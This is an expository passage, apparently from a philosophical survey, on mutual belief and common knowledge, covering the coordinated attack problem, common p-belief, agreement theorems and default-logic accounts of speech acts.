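Let q be the proposition that Bob has received Ann's message, which is true only in *arrived*. If Ann is trusting, both believe q and p there, so the rule applies. They take for granted that whenever q is true, both believe q and p. Since both believe q, both believe that both believe p, and repeating this step gives every further level. If Ann is strict, the rule doesn't apply, because she doesn't believe q in *arrived*. The proposition q plays the same role as the open situation in Lewis's definition, except that Lewis derives reasons to believe, while the rule gives beliefs.

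If Ann and Bob mutually believe p and mutually believe q, they also mutually believe "p and q". They mutually believe p in a world exactly when p is true in every world reachable from it in one or more steps, where each step leads to a world that Ann or Bob considers possible in the one before. If q is also true in all of those worlds, so is "p and q". Ann and Bob can therefore go from "room 2" and "noon" to "room 2 at noon" without any further exchange. Stalnaker's picture of common ground as one set of open possibilities depends on mutual beliefs combining in this way. High probabilities do not always do so, because p and q can each be highly probable when "p and q" is not.

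The drawback of this convenience is that agents in a possible-worlds model believe everything that follows from what they believe, which Lismont and Mongin list among the standard objections. They also study agents who draw consequences from single beliefs but don't always put separate beliefs together. Such an agent may believe every item on the endless list without believing them all jointly, so the fixed point is a stronger condition than the list.

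### Lacking a mutual belief without realizing it

An agent has *negative introspection* if, whenever she doesn't believe something, she believes that she doesn't believe it. Ann and Bob both have it in every version of the model. One might expect their mutual beliefs to have it too, so that whenever they lack a mutual belief, they mutually believe that they lack it.

If Ann is trusting, she can wrongly believe that she and Bob have a mutual belief. In *lost*, Bob hasn't heard about the move, so they don't mutually believe that the meeting is in room 2. But Ann considers only *arrived* possible, where they do mutually believe it, so she believes that they have a mutual belief. The problem also affects *unmoved*, where Ann has sent nothing. Both correctly believe that they have no mutual belief about room 2. But Bob can't rule out that the channel has lost a message, and in that case Ann would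 believe that they had a mutual belief. So they don't mutually believe that they have no mutual belief about room 2.

Colombetti obtained this result for agents with consistent and fully introspective beliefs, and Lismont and Mongin give a three-world example. Bonanno and Nehring, in *Varieties of Interpersonal Compatibility of Beliefs*, give a two-world example. They also show that if the agents' own beliefs are consistent and have negative introspection, their mutual beliefs have negative introspection exactly when nobody can be wrong in believing that the group mutually believes something.

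For one half of the proof, suppose that Ann and Bob lack a certain mutual belief, and that neither can wrongly believe they have it. Then neither believes that they have it, and each is aware of not believing so. By the fixed-point equation, if they had it, each would believe that they did. So each can conclude that they lack it. Since this happens whenever they lack it, the induction rule implies that they mutually believe they lack it.

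Common knowledge does have negative introspection if each agent's knowledge does, because nobody can know something false. It is much less realistic to assume that nobody believes something false. The father and son with the shell were both wrong about what they mutually believed, and neither had any reason to say so. People can lack a mutual belief without being in a position to agree that they lack it, so they can't count on noticing and repairing the gap.

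### The coordinated attack

The best-known result about common knowledge comes from a problem that the computer scientist Jim Gray described in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley below. If both attack at the same time, they win, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan to attack yet and can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or captured. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will attack with him.

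If General A proposes an attack at dawn, he and General B face the same difficulty as Ann and Bob under the strict standard, because each delivered message adds only one level of belief. A cleverer arrangement might still seem possible, but Halpern and Moses rule out every arrangement in which a general's actions depend only on what he has seen and the time on his clock.

First, they show that the generals can attack only if the attack is common knowledge. Suppose both are attacking under rules that never let one attack alone. General A would also attack in any situation he can't distinguish from the actual one, and in each of those B would attack too. So A knows that both are attacking, and by the same reasoning B knows it too. Since this holds whenever both attack, the attack is common knowledge by the induction rule.

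Next, they show that messages can't produce this common knowledge. They assume that at any time it is possible that no further message will ever arrive. They also assume that a general who receives nothing for a while considers it possible that the other has received nothing in that time either. The argument then removes the delivered messages one at a time:

1. Consider the last message to arrive, and suppose B received it. A has received nothing since then, so he can't distinguish what happened from a case in which this message never reached B.
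2. If a fact is common knowledge in the actual case, A knows that it is. He has the same information in the other case, so he knows it there too. Since what he knows is true, the fact is common knowledge in both cases.
3. The same reasoning works in the opposite direction, so the fact is common knowledge in both cases or in neither.
4. Repeating this for each earlier message leads to a case in which none arrived.

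So a fact is common knowledge after the exchange only if it would have been common knowledge at that moment had no message arrived. If both generals can see the same clock, it can become common knowledge that it is five o'clock, but messages don't help. If no message arrives, the generals don't attack, so the attack is not common knowledge in that case. It therefore never becomes common knowledge, however many messengers get through, and the generals never attack.

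The result does not depend on the infinity in the definition. Fagin and colleagues point out that it also holds in systems with finitely many states, where common knowledge amounts to some finite level of nested knowledge. The generals cannot be guaranteed to attack together, but Halpern and Moses note that if messages are likely enough to arrive, it is easy to design rules under which a general who attacks will very probably not be alone.

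### Weaker kinds of common knowledge

Uncertainty about when a message arrives can prevent common knowledge, even if no message is ever lost. In another example from Halpern and Moses, a message from R2 reaches D2 either at once or after ε seconds, and neither can tell which. R2 has to wait ε seconds to be sure that D2 has it. D2 may have received it at once, so D2 has to wait another ε seconds after receiving it to be sure that R2 is sure. But D2 may have received it late, so R2 can't be sure that D2's wait is over until 2ε seconds after sending. Each further level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another ε seconds, so they never reach common knowledge, however small ε is. They would reach it if the delay were exactly known, or if they shared a clock and the message stated when R2 sent it.

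Common knowledge is difficult to attain because everyone has to acquire it at the same instant. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023) point out in *Common Knowledge, Regained* that no new idea from a video meeting is common knowledge when the meeting ends, because internet delays vary. A handshake would not be common knowledge either, because people take slightly different times to perceive it. Fagin and colleagues recommend ignoring such delays when they make no difference to the task. In the muddy children puzzle, if each child needs between 8 and 10 milliseconds to take in what the father says, a model in which they all hear him at once still predicts their answers correctly. The model would be inadequate only if the children had to answer at exactly the same moment.

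Halpern and Moses offer three weaker states for cases in which timing does matter. Each replaces "everyone knows" in the fixed-point equation:

- *ε-common knowledge*: everyone comes to know within an interval of ε seconds. It suits actions that have to happen within ε seconds of each other.
- *Eventual common knowledge*: everyone knows at some time or other. It suits actions that everyone must take sooner or later.
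- *Timestamped common knowledge*: everyone knows at a stated time on his or her own clock, even if the clocks disagree.

The first two don't help the generals. If messages can get lost, neither general ever attacks under a rule which ensures that if one attacks, the other eventually will too. The third doesn't help either, because it implies eventual common knowledge as long as every clock is sure to reach the stated time. These states deal with uncertainty about when a message will arrive, but not about whether it will.

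The generals' case also shows why the equation matters. If every messenger gets through and the generals keep acknowledging each other's messages forever, then everyone will eventually know that A favors attacking, everyone will eventually know that everyone will eventually know it, and so on at every level. Yet the generals never have eventual common knowledge that A favors attacking.

Gonczarowski and Moses have since proposed a definition that doesn't require simultaneity. It ties each agent's knowledge to an event, so that when Ann sends her message, she knows that Bob, when he receives it, will know that she knew when she sent it, and so on. A note carried by pigeon for seven or eight hours can produce common knowledge in this sense if pigeons always arrive. If the note can get lost, Ann doesn't know that Bob will ever receive it.

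They contrast their proposal with the "action-stamped common belief" of Friedenberg and Halpern (2023). In this kind of belief, if and when Ann acts, she believes that if and when Bob acts, he believes the same of her, and so on. It can hold even when messages are lost, because the condition on Bob applies only if he acts.

### Mutual belief on trust

The theorem is about knowledge, and the second step of its proof relies on the fact that if General A knows that something is common knowledge, then it is. The same inference fails for mutual belief, because beliefs can be false. A trusting Ann can't distinguish *lost* from *arrived*. In both cases she believes that she and Bob have a mutual belief, but they have it only in *arrived*. So a single message can create mutual belief over a channel on which no number of messages can create common knowledge.

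The generals could trust their messenger in the same way. They would then attack together whenever he got through, but A would attack alone whenever he didn't.

Halpern and Moses consider agents who are "eager" in this sense. In the example with the uncertain delay, R2 believes that the message is common knowledge as soon as R2 sends it, and D2 believes so as soon as it arrives. R2 is wrong for at most ε seconds, after which they believe the same thing. Distributed databases have a similar "window of vulnerability" while their sites record a new transaction at slightly different times. Over a lossy channel, however, the mistake may never end. In *lost*, Ann stays wrong until something corrects her.

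Halpern and Moses suggest a test for when it is safe to act on such a belief, which they call *internal knowledge consistency*. Roughly, agents pass if they never learn anything that conflicts with the assumption that their beliefs are true. Before the meeting, a trusting Ann passes. Sending a message and hearing nothing back is consistent with *arrived*, where her beliefs are true, and Bob's hearing nothing is consistent with *unmoved*, where his are true. But at noon in *lost*, Ann is sitting alone in room 2, which is consistent with neither *arrived* nor *unmoved*.

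The test works well for the muddy children, who never find out that they heard their father a few milliseconds apart. It is less useful for people who rely on a mutual belief to meet, because they will soon find out if the belief is false. If Ann was entitled to trust the channel, it was because nine messages in ten arrive or because nothing suggested that this one had been lost. The logic of Cp is the same in both cases and doesn't determine which reason, if either, is good enough.

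## Mutual belief as a matter of probability

After Ann sends her message, she is 90 percent sure that Bob has it. An all-or-nothing logic represents only whether she believes he has it, which depends on how strict she is about what counts as belief. Economists have a theory that also represents how sure she is. In their notation, p is a number between 0 and 1, not a proposition, and capital letters stand for events, which are sets of possible worlds. An agent *p-believes* an event if, given what she knows, she assigns it a probability of at least p. So Ann 0.9-believes that Bob has the message, but she doesn't 0.95-believe it.

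An event is *common p-belief* in a group when everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on without end.

### Evident events

Nobody could check this series level by level, but Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, found a finite test. An event is *p-evident* if everyone p-believes it whenever it is true. By their theorem, an event X is common p-belief in a world exactly when some p-evident event F is true in that world and everyone p-believes X whenever F is true.

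*Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) gives a short proof. Suppose F is true, and that whenever F is true, everyone p-believes both F and X. Since everyone p-believes F, and F guarantees that everyone p-believes X, everyone also p-believes that everyone p-believes X. Repeating the step gives every higher level.

For the other direction, let F be the event that every level of the series holds. We have to show that F is p-evident:

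1. Agents are certain of their own p-beliefs. So if everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes X, then everyone does p-believe X. Each level therefore implies the one before it, and the levels form a shrinking series of events.
2. If every event in a shrinking series has a probability of at least p, so does the event that all of them hold, because its probability is the limit of theirs.
3. So where every level holds, everyone p-believes that every level holds.

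The evident event F plays the same role as the open situation in Lewis's definition. For Ann and Bob, F is the event that Ann sent the message and it arrived. When F occurs, Bob is certain of it and Ann gives it probability 0.9, so F is 0.9-evident. Both are then certain that the meeting is in room 2. A single delivered message, with no reply, is therefore enough for common 0.9-belief that the message arrived and that the meeting is in room 2.

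The probabilities stay the same from level to level because Ann's doubt at every level is about whether the message arrived. She gives 0.9 to Bob believing that the meeting is in room 2, and also 0.9 to him believing that she 0.9-believes that he believes it. Both are true if and only if the message arrived. By contrast, the chance that every message in an exchange arrives shrinks as the number of messages grows.

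If the channel loses the message, Ann still gives a probability of 0.9 to the claim that she and Bob have this common 0.9-belief, but she is wrong. Bob has heard nothing, so if half of all meetings move, he gives only 1/11 to the claim that this one has. With p set at 0.95, the series fails at the second level even when the message arrives. The strict Ann and the trusting Ann differ only in their thresholds, which are above 0.9 for the strict Ann and at or below 0.9 for the trusting one.

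### Noise in what people see

Common p-belief is harder to reach when people are unsure about a quantity. In an example that Kajii and Morris discuss, two people each see a number on a circle, like the minutes on a clock face, and their numbers differ at random by up to ε. Let X be the event that both numbers lie outside a certain stretch of the circle. Someone whose number is right at the edge of the stretch thinks there is only a one-half chance that the other number is outside it. For her to be 90 percent sure of X, her number must be at least 0.8ε outside the stretch. For her to be 90 percent sure that the other person's number is also that far outside, hers must be another 0.8ε away. Each further level of belief requires another 0.8ε, until no part of the circle is left.

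In general, each level subtracts (2p − 1)ε. For any p above one half, X is never common p-belief once the noise is small enough, although with no noise it is common p-belief whenever it is true.

At p = 1, each level subtracts the full ε, much as each level subtracts 3% from the height of the mast in Lederman's argument. If the contestants' impressions vary in the way Kajii and Morris describe, requiring a probability of 0.9 instead of certainty reduces the amount subtracted at each level by only a fifth. Ann and Bob avoid the problem because Bob always knows whether he has the message.

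### Iterated p-belief and a six-state example

Mutual belief in X can require that everyone believe that everyone believes X, or that every chain of individual beliefs hold, such as Ann believing that Bob believes X. The choice makes little difference for outright beliefs, but Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, shows that it matters a great deal for p-belief. An event is *iterated p-belief* if every chain of individual p-beliefs about it holds.

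Morris's example has six equally likely states, which we can picture as the rolls of a die. Ann learns which of the sets {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6} contains the roll. Bob learns only whether the roll is in {1, 3, 4} or {2, 5, 6}. The roll counts as low if it is 1, 2 or 3, and p is 0.6.

| Belief, to degree 0.6 | Rolls for which it holds |
|---|---|
| Ann believes that the roll is low | 1, 2, 3 |
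| Bob believes that the roll is low | 1, 3, 4 |
| Ann believes that Bob believes it | 3, 4 |
| Bob believes that Ann believes it | 1, 3, 4 |
| Both believe it | 1, 3 |
| Both believe that both believe it | 3 |
| Both believe that both believe that both believe it | none |

Longer chains only repeat the sets in the third and fourth rows, so every chain holds when the roll is 3. The event is iterated 0.6-belief for that roll, but it is not common 0.6-belief for any roll.

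This happens because Bob, when the roll is 3, knows only that it is 1, 3 or 4. He gives a probability of 2/3 to Ann believing that the roll is low, since she believes it on a 1 or a 3. He also gives 2/3 to her believing that he believes it, since she does so on a 3 or a 4. But both are true only on a 3, to which he gives 1/3. Iterated p-belief requires him to believe each claim separately, while common p-belief requires him to believe that both are true. An agent who is certain of each of two things is certain of both together, so the definitions agree at probability 1. Below 1, common p-belief still implies iterated p-belief, but the converse can fail.

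Morris proves that a very high degree of iterated belief does not in general guarantee even a modest degree of common belief, if that degree is above one half. For example, an event can be iterated 0.999-belief with a probability of at least 0.999 and yet never be common 0.501-belief. Morris's construction of such an event needs about 5 × 10^13213 states.

A number this large suggests that the worst cases are far from everyday life. For a fixed number of states n, Morris shows that iterated p-belief does imply common belief to degree 1 − 2ⁿ(1 − p). With six states, iterated 0.999-belief therefore gives common 0.936-belief. But a conversation with ten independent yes-or-no uncertainties has 1,024 states, and the formula then guarantees nothing unless p is almost indistinguishable from 1. Morris regards these bounds as very loose, so common belief in ordinary conversations may be much stronger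 than the formula guarantees.

### When knowing less would help

In the die example, Ann and Bob could have common 0.6-belief that the roll is low if Ann learned only whether it was low. On a 1 or a 3, she and Bob would each give 2/3 to the event "1 or 3", which makes that event 0.6-evident. Both would also 0.6-believe that the roll is low, so that belief would be common. Ann's extra information in the original example prevents this, because on a 1 she can't rule out a 2, and on a 2 Bob doubts that the roll is low.

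Morris calls an event *weak common p-belief* if it is common p-belief given what people actually know, or would be if they ignored some of it. This can differ greatly from common p-belief. Suppose a random process picks a whole number. It picks 0 with probability 0.01, and each later number is 1 percent less likely than the one before. Two people who know only this have common 0.99-belief that the number isn't 0. Now suppose one of them learns whether it is 0, "1 or 2", "3 or 4" and so on, and the other learns whether it is "0 or 1", "2 or 3" and so on. Someone who hears "0 or 1" gives 1 a probability slightly below one half. Someone who hears "1 or 2" gives 1 a probability slightly above one half, and if the number is 1, the other person has heard "0 or 1". The same reasoning applies to each higher pair, so even if the number is 1,000 and both are certain that it isn't 0, they don't have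 common p-belief of this for any p of one half or more. Extra acknowledgements over an unreliable channel can have the same effect.

Both of Morris's results make common p-belief awkward as an account of what conversation builds up, since people normally assume that learning more can only add to what they share. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, propose a definition on which the two kinds of series agree again. They call X *(δ, ε)-common knowledge* on an event F under two conditions:

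- Each agent can nearly tell whether F holds. That is, some event that she can identify exactly differs from F by at most a fraction δ of F's probability.
- F nearly guarantees X, so the part of F in which X is false has at most a fraction ε of F's probability.

Let F again be the event that Ann sent the message and it arrived. Bob can tell whether F holds. Ann can tell only whether she sent a message, not whether it arrived, and the channel loses one message for every nine that arrive. Since F guarantees that the meeting is in room 2, that fact is (1/9, 0)-common knowledge on F.

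The two kinds of series agree because every event in either one has to meet both conditions directly, so small errors don't accumulate from level to level. But the definition describes an event as a whole, not what is true in a single world. It measures how close a type of situation comes to being public, which is less helpful to someone who wants to know about the situation after one particular message.

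### The cost of combining beliefs

Bob's trouble with the die also arises when people combine ordinary facts. If an agent p-believes each of two things, her chances of being wrong about them can add up, so her degree of belief in both together is only guaranteed to be at least 2p − 1. For K things, the guarantee falls to 1 − K(1 − p).

Suppose Ann and Bob take ten things for granted in planning their meeting, each with a probability of 0.95. The probability that all ten are true could be as low as 0.5. If the ten are independent, it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. A plan that depends on all ten is then little better than a coin toss, though each item looks safe by itself. With twenty such items, the probability that all are true could be as low as zero.

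Common belief also depends on whether facts are sent together. If Ann sends the room and the time in one message and it arrives, "room 2 at noon" is common 0.9-belief. If she sends them in separate messages and both arrive, each fact is common 0.9-belief but their combination isn't, because Ann assigns a probability of only 0.81 to Bob's having both messages.

This problem also affects the definition of mutual belief. The fixed-point equation puts both of its parts inside a single belief, whereas in Monderer and Samet's theorem everyone p-believes X and p-believes the evident event F separately. Requiring everyone to p-believe the two together gives a stronger state, which Morris calls *repeated common p-belief*. Common 0.9-belief guarantees only repeated common 0.8-belief.

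Ann could avoid the loss by keeping probabilities for whole combinations of facts and working out each conjunction when she needs it. She would never treat "room 2 and noon" as safer than it is. But she would give up the main convenience of all-or-nothing mutual beliefs, which she can combine without calculating probabilities.

### Where a threshold could come from

If mutual belief is common p-belief for some high enough p, something has to set the value of p, and one thing that can is the stakes. Suppose Ann and Bob can each choose a safe option worth 0 or a joint plan that gives each of them 9 if both take part. Anyone who tries the plan alone loses 10. Morris's formula for games like this gives Ann a break-even probability of 10/19, or about 0.53. She should take part if she thinks Bob is more likely than that to take part. If the loss from acting alone were 81, the break-even probability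 would be 0.9. With any larger loss, her nine-in-ten confidence in the message wouldn't be enough.

This answer is principled, but it makes mutual belief depend on the decision being made. The same message might give Ann and Bob a mutual belief about room 2 when they are meeting for coffee but not when one of them is carrying a large sum of cash. If they have different amounts to lose, their thresholds differ, and each has to consider both.

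Thomason also thinks that people adjust their standards to risk, but describes the adjustment less tidily. In one example, a nervous driver wants to cross a busy road at night. He looks left, then right, and by the time he looks left again he no longer believes that the right is clear. After several rounds he sees that he will never get across this way, so he decides that if the right was clear a moment ago, it still is, and he drives. He has lowered his threshold for belief, without any better evidence, because he can't act without the belief.

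Thomason grants that expected utility could explain a similar case, but holds that people reason from beliefs far more often than they calculate utilities. The driver example is a reason not to read too much into a formula, because a break-even point is the threshold that would suit people's payoffs, whereas impatience lowers the driver's threshold.

### How far people can disagree

A theorem about common knowledge has a weaker version for common p-belief. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start from the same probabilities can't "agree to disagree". If their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Monderer and Samet showed that if the updated probabilities are only common p-belief, they can differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, halved this bound to 1 −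 p. So if Ann and Bob's estimates of the chance of rain are common 0.9-belief, they can differ by at most 0.1.

This follows because Ann and Bob each give a probability of at least p to the set of worlds in which they both p-believe the evident event. Since they started from the same probabilities, they also agree on the probability of rain within that set, x. Each one's estimate is therefore an average in which x has a weight of at least p, and whatever they disagree about has a weight of at most 1 − p. Both estimates must then lie between px and px + (1 − p), a range only 1 − p wide.

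Neeman also gives an example that reaches the limit. It sets p at 0.9 and has three worlds, with probabilities 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11. Ann can tell only whether the third world is actual, and Bob only whether the first is. The event occurs in the first two worlds. In the middle world, Ann is certain of the event and Bob gives it a probability of 0.9. These estimates are common 0.9-belief in that world because Ann and Bob each give it a probability of 0.9.

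The theorem is good evidence that common p-belief counts as an approximation to common knowledge, since the consequences weaken gradually as p falls. Morris shows that weak common p-belief is enough for a bound of 2(1 − p), so the result can hold even when people have extra information that prevents common p-belief. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang 2025) extends the result to a broad family of ways to represent belief, including rankings, so it doesn't depend on numerical probabilities either.

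The shared starting point is a strong assumption for dialogue, however. Two people who start with different views about how often it rains can stay further apart than Neeman's bound allows, no matter how openly they state their estimates.

Where the assumption does hold, some noise in the conversation is tolerable. Pawlowitsch and colleagues consider two people who repeatedly tell each other their current estimates of a quantity over a channel that adds random errors. If the variance of the errors is at most ε and the variance of the quantity is V, the average squared gap between their estimates is at most 2√(εV) in the long run. For example, if the quantity has a standard deviation of 10 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the root-mean-square gap is at most about 1.4. The bound depends on the variance of the errors but not on the shape of their distribution.

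### Believed to a degree, or probably believed

If the message was lost, "Ann and Bob mutually believe to degree 0.9 that the meeting is in room 2" is false, because it is a claim about both of them. "Ann is 90 percent sure that she and Bob mutually believe it" is about Ann alone, so it is true whether or not the message arrived. The two claims are easy to confuse, especially here, where the number is the same.

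In *Scorekeeping in an Uncertain Language Game*, DeVault and Stone (2006) argue that an agent trying to track the second kind of probability can get stuck. Their example comes from COREF, a program that works with a person to identify objects on a screen. A director says "the target is a diamond", meaning a rhombus, as on playing cards. The matcher thinks it 60 percent likely that the director meant a jewel and 40 percent likely a rhombus, and replies "ok". The director then adds that the diamond is red. The screen shows a red rhombus but no red jewel.

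If the matcher's probabilities are about what the director has contributed to the conversation, this problem is easy to fix. The word "red" rules out the jewel, so the probability of the rhombus rises from 0.4 to 1.

Now suppose that the probabilities are about what the pair mutually believe, and that the matcher has settled on the jewel. He knows that he doesn't believe the target is a rhombus, so he must give zero probability to a mutual belief that it is. He gives 0.6 to a mutual belief that it is the jewel and 0.4 to there being no mutual belief about the shape. When the word "red" rules out the jewel, Bayesian updating can't raise the probability of the rhombus above zero. He concludes, correctly, that they have no mutual belief about the shape, which doesn't help him find the target.

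DeVault and Stone's example assumes outright beliefs, but the same difficulty arises with p-belief. The matcher knows that his own probability for the rhombus is 0.4, so he is certain that the rhombus isn't common p-belief for any p above 0.4, and again he has nothing to update. He needs probabilities for what the director did, like Ann's probability of 0.9 that her message arrived.

In place of mutual belief, DeVault and Stone propose that speakers keep track of an objective context, the results of what each party has intentionally done so far. They compare it to a game of chess by email. The position on the board depends on the moves the players have sent, even if one or both have forgotten where a knight is. Each player's private record can be wrong or uncertain, but it is a record of the real position. Designers can also check the objective context against a collection of dialogues, which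 shows what people said and which objects they chose but not their nested beliefs.

The comparison with chess works less well when the players disagree, because an email log would settle a dispute over a knight, but no log records whether the director had a rhombus or a jewel in mind. COREF also lets one party change the context by unspoken steps that the other doesn't know about, so the objective context may contain things that the two don't share. Like public commitments, the objective context helps a speaker predict what the hearer will think only if she can also estimate what is in his private record. DeVault and Stone accept that mutual belief is worth aiming for, but they regard it as a possible result of successful conversation, not as what each party's record is about.

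### A defence and a doubt

The philosopher Cédric Paternotte thinks that a probabilistic account can describe real people. In *Being realistic about common knowledge*, Paternotte (2011) argues that existing accounts of common knowledge are either too strong for people with limited minds or too weak to describe the state those people are in. Paternotte proposes a realistic definition based on Lewis's account and shows that it is formally equivalent to probabilistic common belief. This is to be expected, because p-evident events play the same role as Lewis's open situation. A probability would also specify how strong a reason has to be, which Lewis left open.

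A probabilistic account of mutual belief would still have to specify a particular probability. In *The Fragility of Common Knowledge*, Paternotte (2017) addresses how strong the common belief must be by drawing on work that relates an individual's plain beliefs to her probabilities. On this answer, common knowledge is fragile because it can disappear when the group grows or the epistemic context changes. For example, if Ann writes to seven people over her channel, the chance that all of them get the message is already less than half.

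Thomason doubts that anyone can develop a successful probabilistic account. In Thomason's view, believing something means excluding the other possibilities for the purposes of a decision. Someone who plans her day around driving to work assumes that the car will start, without working out the chance that it won't. Even a gambler at the races, who does act on probabilities, assumes that the track will pay out on a winning ticket. Within a given decision, such beliefs have a probability of 1, and so do mutual beliefs formed in the same way. People settle them while framing the problem, before they consider any probabilities.

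Thomason offers a rival picture of deliberation more than an argument that the probabilistic account fails, and his picture doesn't affect the theorems about common p-belief. Its best support is the problem with conjunctions. People plan on ten assumptions at once, which makes sense if each has a probability of 1 for the time being, but much less sense if each has a probability of 0.95. However, the people in Thomason's own examples need something like probability earlier, when they decide what to take for granted. The driver and the person who emailed an accountant both decide this partly by judging how likely they are to be wrong, and Thomason allows for this with "rough estimates of likelihoods and risks".

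## Mutual belief as a default assumption

Someone who hears that the zoo has a new bird will conclude that it can fly. If she then learns that it is a penguin, she will drop that conclusion, even though nobody told her anything false. Moore (1985), in *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic*, regards this as ordinary commonsense reasoning, in which people draw conclusions from partial information and retract some of them when they learn more. Logicians call a logic *nonmonotonic* if a new premise can remove a conclusion, which never happens in classical logic.

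The zoo visitor relied on a *default*, the rule that if something is a bird, and nothing she knows conflicts with its being able to fly, then it can fly. Ann can similarly conclude that Bob has her message, because messages normally arrive and nothing suggests that this one went astray. She believes this outright, without attaching a probability, and can combine it with her other beliefs as freely as on the all-or-nothing view, but she would give it up if she received an error notice.

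### From saying to believing

A *speech act* is something a person does by speaking, such as informing or promising. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence tried to describe speech acts by their effects, the way other actions are described in planning programs. When Ann tells Bob that the meeting is in room 2, the obvious effect is that he believes it, but he may be convinced that it is in room 1, or think that Ann is lying or misinformed.

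Appelt and Konolige (1988), in *A Practical Nonmonotonic Theory for Reasoning about Speech Acts*, describe two earlier ways of dealing with this. One was to look for an effect weak enough that every statement has it, such as Bob's believing that Ann wants him to believe p, and to derive the rest from a general theory of rational behavior. Appelt and Konolige reply that one can construct a counterexample to any such effect, and that the derivations are long even in ordinary cases. Cohen and Levesque instead made the effects conditional on the context. Some of their conditions concern what Ann and Bob do not believe, so a program would need an explicit record of their ignorance, which is difficult or even impossible to provide.

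A default doesn't need such a record, because it applies unless something is known to block it. Raymond Perrault built a theory of declarative sentences on this idea in *An Application of Default Logic to Speech Act Theory* (1990). As Perrault explains in *Towards a Semantic Theory of Discourse*, a sentence of a certain form conveys a certain attitude, but the speaker may not have it, since liars use the same sentences as honest people. The inference from what Ann says to what she believes should therefore normally hold but allow exceptions.

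The theory has five rules. In the table, B(x,t) p means that agent x believes p at time t. A single arrow marks a strict rule and a double arrow marks a default.

| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | B(x,t) p → B(x,t+1) B(x,t) p | Agents remember what they believed |
| Persistence | B(x,t+1) B(x,t) p → B(x,t+1) p | Agents still believe what they remember believing |
| Observability | x does a at t, and y observes this → B(y,t+1) (x did a at t) | Agents believe that the acts they observe took place |
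| Belief transfer | B(x,t) B(y,t) p ⇒ B(x,t) p | Agents normally believe what they think others believe |
| Declarative | x utters p at t ⇒ B(x,t) p | Speakers normally believe what they say |

A default applies only if its conclusion is consistent with everything else. Each agent's beliefs must also be consistent, so if Ann believes that p is false, no default can make her believe p.

Another principle lets agents attribute default reasoning to each other. If "A ⇒ B" is a default, then so is "x believes A ⇒ x believes B", for every agent x and every time. Bob can therefore use the declarative rule to work out what Ann believes. The principle also applies to the defaults it produces, so Ann can work out what Bob will conclude about her beliefs.

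*A Cognitive Model for Conversation* (Asher and Lascarides, 2012) lists Sincerity, a default similar to the declarative rule, among the axioms of later logics of conversation, but limits it to cooperative speakers.

### An honest message and a lie

Suppose for now that Bob has no idea where the meeting is. Ann believes that it is in room 2, which is again the proposition p, and sends him the message. He reads it, and both take it for granted that he has. Bob then reasons as follows:

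1. By observability, he believes that Ann asserted p.
2. He applies the declarative rule on her behalf and concludes that she believed p when she asserted it.
3. By memory and persistence, which he takes to hold for her too, she still believes p.
4. By belief transfer, he believes p himself.

Ann believed p from the start and still does, by memory and persistence. Both of them now believe p, so the first level, Ep, holds.

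Ann assumes that Bob has read the message, so she believes that he believes that she asserted p. She can then work through steps 2 to 4 from his point of view and conclude that he believes p and that he believes she believes p. Bob already has the matching belief about her from step 3, so EEp holds too. To reach the third level, Bob has to reproduce Ann's reasoning, which he can do only if he believes that she believes he has read the message. Each further level requires another round of such reasoning and another level of belief that he has read it.

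The rules therefore derive mutual belief in what Ann said from mutual belief that she said it, but they don't explain how that initial mutual belief arises. Traum (1991), in *Towards a Computational Theory of Grounding in Natural Language Conversation*, objects that this use of observability makes an utterance mutually understood merely because someone produced it in the hearer's presence, which leaves acknowledgements and repairs with no function. The gap is easy to see over the unreliable channel, because Ann can't observe Bob reading. One can fill it with a further default that sent messages are normally read. Ann then reasons like the trusting Ann of the possible-worlds model.

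Now suppose that Ann believes the meeting is in room 1 and lies to Bob, who suspects nothing. His four steps depend only on his belief that she asserted p, so he ends up with the same beliefs as before, including the false belief that they mutually believe p.

Ann's beliefs about Bob's beliefs are also the same as in the honest case. She expects him to believe p and to think that she believes it, but she doesn't come to believe p herself. The declarative rule can't give her that belief because it would contradict the one she had when she spoke. Belief transfer would let her adopt p from Bob, but her belief in room 1 persists and prevents that. The same rules cover honest statements and successful lies, and they correctly predict that liars don't come to believe their own lies.

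### What the rules get wrong

The rules handle a speaker with no opinion less well. Suppose Ann has no idea where the meeting is and tells Bob that it is in room 2. The declarative rule can't give her a belief about the room, since she had none when she spoke. But she can still predict that Bob now believes the meeting is in room 2, and belief transfer then lets her adopt that belief from him, even though he heard it only from her. Appelt and Konolige point out that the only thing she has to count against this is her memory of having had no opinion before, which doesn't block the transfer because it is compatible with having one now.

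Adding a rule that ignorance persists in the same way as belief would not be enough, because Bob had no opinion either, and the rule would stop him from learning anything from Ann. Another remedy is to let belief transfer be blocked by things besides a contradiction with its conclusion. But the defaults would then no longer be *normal*, the term for defaults that only such a contradiction can block. A theory with normal defaults always has at least one *extension*, a consistent set of conclusions that the theory allows, while other default theories may have none.

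The theory also can't handle the original example, in which Bob expects the meeting in room 1. Memory and persistence together imply that he keeps all his earlier beliefs, so after reading Ann's message he still believes the meeting is in room 1 and can't adopt p. If Ann knows what he expects, she can work this out in advance and has no reason to write. Traum objects more generally that people often speak to change beliefs, but Perrault's rules can only add new ones.

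Perrault's rules can also give the wrong result when the hearer already has beliefs about the speaker. Herzig, Lang and Longin (2002), in *I thought you didn't know!*, consider a hearer who thinks that the speaker is sincere and that the speaker doesn't believe p. When the speaker tells him that p, he has to revise his view of the speaker. Suppose Bob had thought that Ann hadn't heard about the move. Under Perrault's rules, he would still think so after she told him about it, the declarative rule would not apply, and he would have to treat her helpful news as insincere.

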